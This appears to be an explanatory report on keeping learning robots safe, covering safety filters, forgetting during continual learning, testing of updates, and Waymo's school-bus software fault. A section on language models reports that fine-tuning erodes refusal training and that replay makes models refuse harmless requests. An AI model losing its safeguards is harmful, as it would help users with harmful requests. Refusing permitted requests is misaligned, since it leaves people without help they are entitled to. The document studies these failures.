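These flights are good evidence that a filter should check its own model, but as individual runs they don't establish a failure rate. The filter tracked only height and vertical speed, both supplied by a motion-capture system. The fast check also gives a weak guarantee, since it covers only the robot's present state. Fisac and colleagues describe a stronger check that covers a whole boundary around the robot, but many robots can't compute it on board in real time.

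### Spills, toppled dishes and open bags

A program can measure the distance to a person, but nobody has an equation for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore have the robot learn from images both to recognise danger and to predict the physical effects of its actions.

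Their filter uses a world model that compresses each camera image into a latent state (a list of numbers describing the scene) and predicts how an action will change it. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a second network learns to tell them apart. This network's output replaces ℓ. A program then estimates V by trying actions inside the world model.

The researchers first tested this in simulation, where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recording, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28. The table compares four versions, each with 50 attempts.

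| Method | Safe success | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter based on estimated risk, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| The same, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The next test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. To train the world model, the researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 demonstrations of lifting the bag safely, and 150 in which sweets spilled. They then gave the arm a deliberately poor policy, trained on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out.

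The filter also worked with Skittles bags in other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. The world model had learned how one kind of bag bends, much as the braking filter had learned the stopping distance of an empty robot. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee in practice, because the world model, the failure labels and the estimate of V can all be wrong. The world model also needs examples of failures before it can predict them, and these are harder to collect when the robot is handling boiling water than when it is handling sweets.

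According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), such a filter can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations and miss even the kinds of failure it has learned to recognise. The paper addresses this by taking the world model's uncertainty into account, which serves the same purpose as the confidence check on the quadrotor.

Engineers also usually have to recompute V for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) lets people set the rule while the robot is in use by showing it an image of the result it must avoid. Its tests include a real robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table with a brush. In a home, the family could show the robot a photo of crumbs on the carpet instead of writing a cost function.

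Researchers have adapted both barrier functions and reachability to VLAs. *VLSA* (2025) uses barrier functions to add a safety layer to an existing VLA without retraining it, on the grounds that retraining is expensive and that reinforcement learning alone usually treats safety as a soft objective. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead uses reachability during training. A vision-language model rates each camera image on questions such as how near the closest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading for it. Another network learns from these ratings to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. If it can, training considers only the reward; otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards safer actions.

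Tayal and Nambi compared this with SafeVLA's method in five simulated environments, with 200 attempts in each. They counted an attempt as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points on average. They also report that safety costs fell by 57 per cent on average, although their results table gives about 47 per cent with all five environments weighted equally.

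Under the stricter definition of success, SafeVLA scored 59 per cent in the search task, compared with 86.5 per cent in the original paper. This suggests that in about a quarter of searches the robot found the object but did something unsafe on the way. ShieldVLA scored 68 per cent in the same task and 45 per cent when an arm had to reach past an obstacle, so most attempts with the arm still failed or broke a rule.

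Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. They describe its safety as measured rather than proven, because the learned estimate can be wrong. The finished policy also runs without a filter, so nothing would intercept its actions if a load of bottles later weakened the brakes.

### What caution costs

Critics of strict filters object that a robot learns from its mistakes, so a filter that prevents them also prevents learning. The first quadrotor flight gives this objection some support. While the filter was in control, the learning program could learn little about its own actions from the results, and Fisac and colleagues found that this slowed learning. Without the filter, though, the quadrotor would have hit the floor within a second and probably could not have continued learning that day.

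Some filters reduce performance much more than others. In the block-lifting test, halving the permitted risk raised the share of unfinished attempts from 4 to 70 per cent, but lowered the share in which a red block fell only from 28 to 22 per cent. The latent filter left no attempts unfinished. In the test with the bag of sweets, it also barely affected a good policy, which spilled one sweet over its 15 runs whether or not the filter was on.

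Tayal and Nambi got similarly mixed results with a barrier-function filter that works from camera images. In simulated house navigation, the filter reduced the average safety cost from 13.2 to 1.2, the lowest of any method they tried there, but the success rate fell from 45 to 24 per cent. In the other four environments, the success rate was higher with the filter than with an unconstrained VLA, partly because any attempt with a violation counted as a failure.

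Crude measures of danger can make robots give up more performance for safety than they need to. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the detailed ratings in their training method with a simple label for collision or no collision, a simulated wheeled robot's safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but its success rate also fell, from 54 to 31 per cent. They attribute this to the label, which did not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable distance and so made the training program switch to safety too early.

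Most of these figures measure how well a robot works under a safety method. Only the quadrotor flights show how a filter affects learning on a real machine, and they lasted only minutes. A household can reduce how often the filter interrupts practice by choosing where the robot practises. In an empty hall, the margin h is large and the filter rarely intervenes, so the robot can practise hard stops there with the same load it will carry past the grandmother at dinner.

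## Does new learning erase safe behaviour?

New training does not affect a safety filter built on fixed equations, because training changes only the policy. But many safe habits, such as gripping a glass lightly or keeping hot tea away from a toddler, have no such equation. They depend on the same weights as everything else the robot has learned, so new training can undo them. Researchers have seen safe behaviour weaken during new training in simulated robots and in language models, even when the new data were harmless. The most effective remedy so far is to keep training on old examples alongside new ones. This also works well for vision-language-action models (VLAs), although three papers that tested it in 2026 measured how well the robots did their chores, not how safely.

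### How shared weights cause forgetting

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose the household robot sets its grip force, in newtons, as

force = w₁ + w₂ × wetness,

where wetness is 0 for a dry object and 1 for a wet one. The robot has learned to hold dry wine glasses with 5 newtons, so w₁ is 5. It has never handled anything wet, and w₂ is still 0. Now the family wants it to hold wet saucepans, which need 15 newtons. The robot grips the first pan with 5, an error of 10. Raising either weight reduces this error equally fast, so ordinary training raises both by the same amount, until w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 5. The pan now gets its 15 newtons, but the next dry glass gets 10 and breaks.

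Setting w₁ to 5 and w₂ to 10 would have worked for both objects. Training didn't reach these values because nothing in the saucepan data favoured them. Researchers have three types of remedy.

Replay methods store some of the old data and mix it into the new training data. If some of the replayed examples are dry glasses, the error on glasses pulls w₁ back to 5, and w₂ has to supply the rest of the force for the pans. But somebody has to store recordings for years, and the robot rehearses only the stored examples.

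Regularisation methods estimate which weights the old task depended on and penalise changes to them. Here they would protect w₁ and leave w₂ free to change. The new training would not need recordings of glasses.

Expansion methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task, so new training can't overwrite an old skill. But the network keeps growing, and in *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that separating tasks this way prevents them from sharing what they have in common. The robot also has to know which weights to use for the task at hand. If it mistakes a glass for a pan, it could use the wrong skill and break the glass, even if it remembers both skills perfectly.

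### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known way to protect weights is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and others published in 2017. While the robot learns a new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)².

- L_new(θ) is the error on the new task, such as gripping saucepans. Ordinary training would minimise this term alone.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ\* is its value when the robot finished learning the old task. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so moving a weight twice as far costs four times as much.
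- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the old task. A high value makes the weight expensive to move, as if a stiff spring held it in place.
- λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

To estimate Fᵢ, a program runs the old policy and records its actions. For each action, it calculates how much a small change in the weight would alter the logarithm of the action's probability, then squares the result and averages over all the actions. In the grip example, changing w₂ has no effect when the glass is dry, so the importance of w₂ is zero and training can raise it to 10 without penalty.

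This works because the robot has a spare weight. If it couldn't sense wetness, a single weight would have to set the force for both objects. If the old and new tasks counted equally, EWC would settle on 10 newtons, which is too much for the glass and too little for the pan. Changing λ would only bring the force closer to what one object needs and further from what the other needs.

EWC may also underrate weights that matter for safety, because it calculates a weight's importance from the actions in a sample. Coursey and colleagues took their sample from the last episode of each task. If nobody fell in front of the robot during that episode, the weights that make it stop for a fallen person may seem unimportant. The formula also contains no measure of harm.

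### Running with a missing leg

In April 2026, Coursey and colleagues published experiments on how well existing methods meet their definition of safe continual learning. In one, a simulated two-legged robot called the half-cheetah had to run forward without using too much motor effort. Every moment it spent above 3.21 metres per second counted as a violation. After each million steps of training, the simulator removed or restored a leg. The robot ran with both legs, then without the back one, then with both again, then without the front one, and later returned to each of these bodies at least once.

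The researchers compared eight methods. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, ignores the speed limit. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID train with a limit on violations, which the last two enforce through an adjustable penalty. Plain EWC and experience replay protect old skills but don't account for safety.

The researchers proposed the remaining two. Safe EWC subtracts 5 points from the reward for each unit of cost and also applies the EWC penalty. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but divides each action's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 plus its cost, which reduces the importance of weights behind costly actions. This is meant to let the robot forget dangerous behaviour and keep the rest.

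The robot gained reward by learning to use a body. Forgetting in the table is the share of that gain it had lost when it returned to that body. A value of 0.588 means it had lost about 59 per cent.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,553 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
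| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

CPO reduced the cost by 93 per cent compared with PPO but forgot most of what it had learned between visits. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot much less, but its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because the task rewards speeds above the limit. Experience replay forgot least, but mainly because this version hardly learned to run. Its cost was also low because the robot could barely move and so couldn't break the speed limit.

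Cost-Fisher EWC was almost as unsafe as plain EWC. It makes dangerous actions easier to forget but doesn't penalize them, so the robot will learn to speed again as long as speeding earns reward.

Costs were similar for a four-legged robot with a similar speed limit: 9,181 for PPO, 886 for CPO and 312 for Safe EWC. Forgetting was close to zero for most methods, but this is little evidence of how well they remember, because they were still improving when the old bodies came back and what they had learned in the meantime often helped. CPO had learned faster, and it forgot 30 per cent.

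### Reaching past a mug

In the third experiment, which is closer to housework, a simulated arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, with two million training steps for each task. A coffee mug stood in the way, and the experiment measured unsafe behaviour by the mug's tilt in degrees.

PPO succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts but did little to avoid the mug. CPO succeeded in 85 per cent, with about 40 per cent less cost. Safe EWC reduced the cost by 78 per cent, but its success rate fell to 14 per cent. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and succeeded in only 1 per cent of attempts. An arm can keep its cost low by staying away from the table, but then it can't turn off the tap.

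Coursey and colleagues blame the difficulty of balancing safety with the task, and the way Safe EWC changes the reward. The size of the penalty may also contribute. In the running tasks, a violation adds 1 to the cost, so the robot loses 5 points. A mug lying on its side adds 90, so the arm loses 450 points at every step until the attempt ends, which can be hundreds of steps later. Early in training, when most movements are clumsy, keeping still may well be the best policy the arm can find.

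The forgetting scores are also hard to interpret here. CPPO-PID scored −0.618, which would normally mean that it performed better on each task when it returned than when it left. But its success rate was 1 per cent, so it had learned almost nothing that it could forget, and dividing by such a small gain makes any random change look large.

To test more directly whether safe behaviour had been forgotten, the researchers plotted the cost around each change of task. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm first moved from the tap to the button. This could be due to inexperience, since the arm had never reached for the button before. But violations rose again when the button task returned, after the arm had already practised it, which is better evidence that CPO had forgotten how to avoid the mug. Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it seldom completed a task, so it may have kept the mug upright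 by acting too cautiously.

### How much did EWC contribute?

The tests don't show that Safe EWC did better because it protects weights. With the half-cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242. Forgetting fell to 0.180 only when the researchers also added the penalty for speeding. They didn't test PPO with the penalty but without EWC, so the penalty alone might explain the improvement. A slower robot may also have a simpler gait to remember. With the mug, EWC did reduce PPO's forgetting, from 0.440 to 0.366.

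The group's 2025 pilot study, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, had made EWC look more effective. It tested CPO, PPO with EWC and Safe EWC on the two running robots. When the half-cheetah got its missing leg back, CPO had lost 47 per cent of its earlier reward, PPO with EWC 26 per cent and Safe EWC 20 per cent. But the pilot didn't test plain PPO. The 2026 study did, and found that PPO without any protection also forgot far less than CPO. Some of the difference in the pilot therefore probably came from using PPO instead of CPO as the basic learning algorithm.

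The later study also tried adding the cost penalty to the training error instead of the reward. Coursey and colleagues report that violations increased and suspect that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms. The results match those of plain EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect.

Differences between the safer methods could also be due to chance. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds, and the results varied widely between runs and tasks. For the half-cheetah, the cost (± standard deviation) was 393 ± 452 for Safe EWC and 496 ± 110 for CPO. PPO's cost in the mug task was 112,210 ± 245,724. The large gap between PPO and the safer methods on the running robots is much more convincing than the safer methods' ranking.

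All the experiments ran in simulation, the safety limits had to hold only on average, and a program told each robot when its task had changed. The forgetting scores measure lost reward or success, so a robot that forgot only how to be careful could still score well. The pilot study offers some reassurance about a household robot with a worn elbow. When only the simulated robot's mass or friction changed, a single policy could learn to handle every version without special protection against forgetting.

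According to Coursey and colleagues, *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) introduced the first safe method for lifelong reinforcement learning. The method learned safe control policies for several simple tasks. Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best fixed solution chosen with hindsight. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the amount of experience, so the average shortfall shrinks. For example, if total regret is 50 points after 100 rounds and 500 points after 10,000 rounds, the average has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 points per round.

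Coursey and colleagues report measurements of their methods but no such guarantee. The 2015 work didn't measure forgetting, which a shrinking average can hide. If a robot needs to stop for a fallen person once in 10,000 chores, failing to stop barely changes its average.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

Large models can lose safe behaviour in a similar way. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer may then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) for a particular job. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the old task and the customer's job as the new one.

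Researchers trained LLaMA2-7B, a small language model, for safety on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on either 5,000 school maths problems or 10,000 programming examples, none of them harmful. Finally, they gave it harmful requests from three test sets and used another model to judge whether its answers were safe.

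| Training method | Unsafe answers after maths | Unsafe answers after programming | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

After ordinary training on maths, the model gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the harmful requests, compared with only 6.2 per cent after training on film reviews.

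Dark experience replay repeats stored safety examples during the new training. It stores each harmful request with the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next word, and training penalises the squared difference between those scores and the new ones. This trains the model to preserve how likely it was to choose each word, as well as which answer it gave. For maths, the store held 250 examples, equal to 5 per cent of the number of maths problems.

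Learning without Forgetting needs no stored examples. It keeps a copy of the safe model and penalises the new model when its internal response to a maths problem differs from the copy's. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was the weakest of the three methods and also lowered the model's programming score from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent.

Replay also preserved safety best when the customer's data were partly harmful. When a fifth of the maths data consisted of harmful examples, dark experience replay kept unsafe answers to 3.5 per cent. Unsafe answers rose to 55.6 per cent under learning without forgetting, which had worked well when a tenth of the data was harmful.

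Replay made the model too cautious. After fine-tuning on maths data that was one-tenth harmful, the model using dark experience replay refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0 per cent for the model using learning without forgetting. A household robot with the same fault might refuse to fetch a bread knife.

Alssum and colleagues obtained similar results with two other small language models. But a refusal in words is simpler to store than a safe movement, which depends on the camera images and the arm's current speed.

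In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-4B on 1,500 pictures of faces with racist questions and answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Like a VLA, the model takes images and text, but it only answers questions and doesn't control a robot. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7. It reached only 41.2 on questions without pictures, so a manufacturer that tested such a model with text alone would have underestimated the damage.

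They then tried to repair the model. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8. Steering, which subtracts a pattern associated with the harmful answers from the network's internal signals, lowered it to 50.4 at best. These repairs recovered much less than replay had preserved in the language models, though the models, data and scores differ too much for a direct comparison. The damage came from deliberately harmful training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a robot learns an ordinary task such as folding towels.

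### Do large robot models forget?

Papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much VLAs forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two of them, Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on sequences of simulated chores. While learning each new task, the models also trained on a stored sample of about 20 per cent of the data from each earlier task. On average, π0's success rate on earlier tasks did not fall, and GR00T's fell by less than 3 percentage points. Three smaller models without such pretraining lost between 13 and 25 points. With only 2 per cent of the old data, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller models lost 40 to 50.

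The resistance depends on replay. Without it, the two VLAs lost 56 to 76 points in the two sets of chores for which the paper gives this comparison. EWC barely helped, with losses of 54 to 77 points. Zhao and colleagues likewise write that VLAs forget severely and that EWC is too rigid for them. They observed that after a model learned a new task, its attention on an old one spread from the relevant cup to the background and the robot's arm. Their remedy also relies on replay. It stores one recording per task, keeps a frozen copy of the earlier model, and trains the new model to preserve the copy's links between images and words.

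The paper on resistance adds that a few steps of retraining restore a skill that a VLA no longer performs well, so the VLA may retain knowledge of that skill. This would save a manufacturer time, but the family may learn that the robot needs retraining only when it breaks a glass.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* that simulated tests make VLAs look better than they are. The chores in such tests resemble one another, and pretraining may have included them. Researchers also often set the scale of the robot's movements using data from all the tasks, including those it hasn't learned yet. A robot in a home can't have that data in advance.

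They therefore tested π0.5, another of Physical Intelligence's VLAs, on real robot arms. They trained it on five one-armed tasks in sequence, with 500 demonstrations per task, and separately on five two-armed tasks, with 300 per task. The tasks included stacking objects, pressing things and folding clothes. Evaluators scored the robot out of 100 based on the steps it completed.

With ordinary training, the robot averaged about 99 points on the first four one-armed tasks just after learning them, but 18 by the end of the sequence, including a zero on one task. Scores on the two-armed tasks fell by 69 points on average. With replay, the final average was 97.2 in both sequences, higher than the 86.9 and 88.0 for models trained on one task each.

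A replay store of 2 per cent, or about ten demonstrations per task, was enough to prevent forgetting in the one-armed sequence, while one demonstration per task left a loss of about 9 points. The robot also had to rehearse often enough, and it lost 21 points when only 5 per cent of training batches came from the store.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real robots than earlier simulated tests had suggested. The contrast is smaller than it seems, because the simulated models also lost most of their skill without replay. The two studies used different models and scores, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse forgetting is on real robots. In both, replay worked far better than continuing to train on new tasks alone.

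None of these three papers measured safety. Their scores record whether the clothes ended up folded or how many steps the robot completed, but not how close the arm came to a person or how hard it pressed. A VLA could keep a perfect score even if it stopped slowing down near people. To detect this, researchers would have to count safety failures before and after the VLA learned a new chore.

AGIBOT and Physical Intelligence already use a form of rehearsal by keeping old recordings in their robots' training data. This should help the robots remember how to restock a freezer or make espresso. But rehearsal protects a safe behaviour only if the recordings include it, and recordings of successful chores may not show anyone falling in front of the robot. Somebody would have to stage that scene, record the robot stopping, and keep the recording even when storage runs short.

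## How can a robot that keeps changing be tested and approved?

Rehearsing old examples makes a robot's cautious behavior more likely to survive an update, but someone still has to check that it has. Direct trials are slow, so manufacturers combine them with cheaper tests and gradual release, and some regulators now approve certain changes in advance. A well-documented update at the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced a fault, and the case shows how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked.

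### Why 3,000 trials?

Suppose a robot does something harmful with probability p each time it does a chore. Its chance of getting through n chores without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough trials that a robot failing exactly that often would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

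The rule of thumb divides 3 by the target rate because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At five minutes a chore, the test takes one robot 250 hours. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one failure needs about 4,740 trials.

Good robots often fail this test too. One that fails once in 3,000 chores is three times better than the target, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of passing. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a robot would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 chores. A manufacturer whose robot has just failed will be tempted to retrain it and try again, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the robot meets the target. If each new version still fails once in 1,000 chores, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. After 14 versions, at least one is more likely than not to have passed.

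The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's real work, so 3,000 runs in one test kitchen are weak evidence about a kitchen with a toddler in it. Most updates change a robot's behaviour only slightly, so results for the old version are still some evidence about the new one. Engineers have no general formula for how much, so a cautious tester would restart the count from zero after each update. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes the mathematical bounds on how deep networks perform under distribution shift as largely trivial.

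### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Collisions are easy to count, but it is harder to judge whether a robot failed when it handed someone a cup of water so abruptly that they nearly dropped it. Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors settle such cases. They watch the robot do each task, divide the recording into short stretches, and mark a stretch as acceptable only if the robot was both safe and in line with people's preferences. The robot then comes with a specification sheet that lists the share of acceptable stretches for each task and how much the auditors disagreed. A buyer might learn from the sheet that the robot sets tables well but should not be used near a stove.

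The auditors can also take part in training. When they reject a stretch, they replace the robot's reward function with another from a prepared set, and training continues. Bharadhwaj admits this isn't yet practical. People can't watch a robot for days of training, a changing reward makes learning harder and may cause forgetting, and somebody has to come up with good replacement rewards.

Another weakness of the sheet is that the share of acceptable stretches doesn't show how bad the others were. If 995 of 1,000 stretches were good, the robot may have put a fork down crookedly in each of the other five, or it may have scalded someone. For a robot that keeps learning, the sheet also needs a date and a version number, and someone has to decide when it expires.

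### Cheaper ways to find a fault

Engineers can run more trials in simulation. A thousand simulated robots working at normal speed can finish 3,000 five-minute chores in a quarter of an hour. But the results show only how the robot performs in the simulator. If the simulator models wet glass badly, a grip that would drop a real glass could pass all 3,000 trials. Engineers therefore get more from simulation by using it to find situations that cause trouble, then repeating those on a real robot.

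Regression tests are a fixed set of situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Engineers run every new version through them and hold it back if it fails. The set should include every accident and near miss the fleet has had, as well as rare emergencies such as someone falling in front of the robot. Regression tests are good at catching lost skills, but they can't catch a fault in a situation nobody put in the set.

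Manufacturers can look for those faults with a trial run often called shadow mode. The old policy controls the robot while the new one receives the same camera images and has its commands logged but not carried out. Engineers then study the moments when the two disagree. If the old policy waits for the grandmother to pass and the new one would have moved off, the log records the difference without any risk to her. But it can't show what would have happened next. Had the new policy moved the arm, the following images would have been different, so the log misses small errors that build up over a chore.

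A manufacturer can release the new policy in stages, installing it on a few robots and watching them before updating the rest. Suppose a fault injures someone on average once every 10,000 robot-days, and the fleet has 10,000 robots. Updating them all at once would injure about one person a day. Updating 100 robots for a month gives 3,000 robot-days and an expected 0.3 injuries. Fewer people get hurt, but the trial has only about a 26 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

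Monitoring should therefore include events more common than injuries, such as hard stops, dropped objects and interventions by the safety filter. If the same fault causes 100 near misses for every injury, the month with 100 robots would produce about 30 near misses, enough to stand out if they are normally rare. The manufacturer can then stop the release and roll the 100 robots back, if each still has a copy of the old version. These checks lower the risk that builds up over years of updates, but none of them guarantees safety.

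### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance makes safety depend less on the learned policy, so less of the robot needs retesting. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

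The decision module relies on a recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. Many times a second, the module calculates the state that the complex controller's next command would lead to. If that state is outside the set, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the household robot is 40 centimetres from a person and moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop, which leaves 15 centimetres to spare. The learned policy outputs a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the next check is a tenth of a second away. By then the robot would be 29.5 centimetres from the person and would need 30.25 centimetres to stop, so it would hit them. The decision module therefore has to brake now, while the robot can still stop in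 time.

Simplex resembles the safety filters that replace a policy's action, but a complete second controller takes over and may keep control for some time. This appeals to regulators because only the decision module and the simple controller need full verification. Engineers can retrain the learned policy every week, and the proof still holds as long as the brakes, load and sensors match its assumptions.

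However, the simple controller needs a safe action to take. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but one holding a pan of boiling water or supporting the grandmother on her way out of the bath can't just stop or let go. The decision module can calculate a braking distance from a laser scanner's measurements, but it needs a learned vision system to tell whether a bottle contains juice or bleach, and that system needs testing too.

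### How an update taught taxis to pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's taxis stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, that a software update was responsible. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the taxis already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classed a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the taxi drive on. The fault came from the combination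 of the feature and the new predictions, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring picked up the first known case, in which a taxi slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall of 3,067 vehicles in December was mostly paperwork, since every taxi already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

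People outside the company were finding cases too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. A taxi had stopped and then driven around the front of a school bus there, close to children who were getting off. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded violations. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned 19 of them in an email to Waymo on 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether the company planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, though the company's account mentions only its own review.

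The last taxi received the fix eight weeks after the first known case. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. No manufacturer could drive that far to test each release.

The August release may not explain every case. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release. Given how far the taxis had driven, NHTSA also thought similar incidents had very likely happened earlier. The update seems to have made an occasional problem more frequent or added a new cause.

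### Did the fix hold?

Waymo maintained that the new software had "meaningfully improved" its taxis' behaviour around school buses (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). But the violations in Austin continued. By late January, according to Blad, the school district had documented 23.

One of these had a cause that the fix didn't address. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed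 the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

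The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 weeks then passed before the query. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second. The weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. NHTSA marked the real numbers as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

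The fix didn't end the violations. It may have removed the fault Waymo described but left others, such as wrong answers from remote workers, though NHTSA hasn't yet established the causes. Waymo would also have learned little about the January case from a regression test for the August fault, because in January the taxi stopped as it should but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

A company can also restrict where its machines operate while it looks for the cause of a problem. Austin's school district repeatedly asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, and was still asking in January. Later that year, after trouble around construction zones, Waymo did keep its vehicles off freeways until it could find and address the causes, according to a further recall report (Waymo, 2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning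 to freeways on 25 June.

### One version or a thousand

The school-bus fault was easy to investigate in several ways. Waymo owns all the taxis and knows which software each one runs. It judged that every vehicle with the release had the fault, so reports from Atlanta and Austin were evidence about the same software, and one fix could go to the whole fleet in 12 days.

A household robot that learns on board gives investigators much less evidence. If one robot in a thousand learns to hurry past the grandmother instead of waiting, the fleet's accident rate hardly changes. A correction that works on one robot may also have a different effect on another. The advantage is that a bad lesson stays in one home, whereas Waymo's reached about 3,000 vehicles.

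Regulators assume that a product has only a few versions, each with a name. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo which version each taxi was running at the time of each incident, in enough detail to distinguish every software and hardware update. It also asked for every relevant change since March 2020, with the date, the reason, and the versions before and after. To answer such questions about a robot that learns on board, a manufacturer would have to keep a copy of the policy after each change. A VLA with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so nightly copies for a year would fill more than 2 terabytes per robot. Storage would be manageable if the manufacturer retrained and saved only a small part of the network.

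### What European law requires
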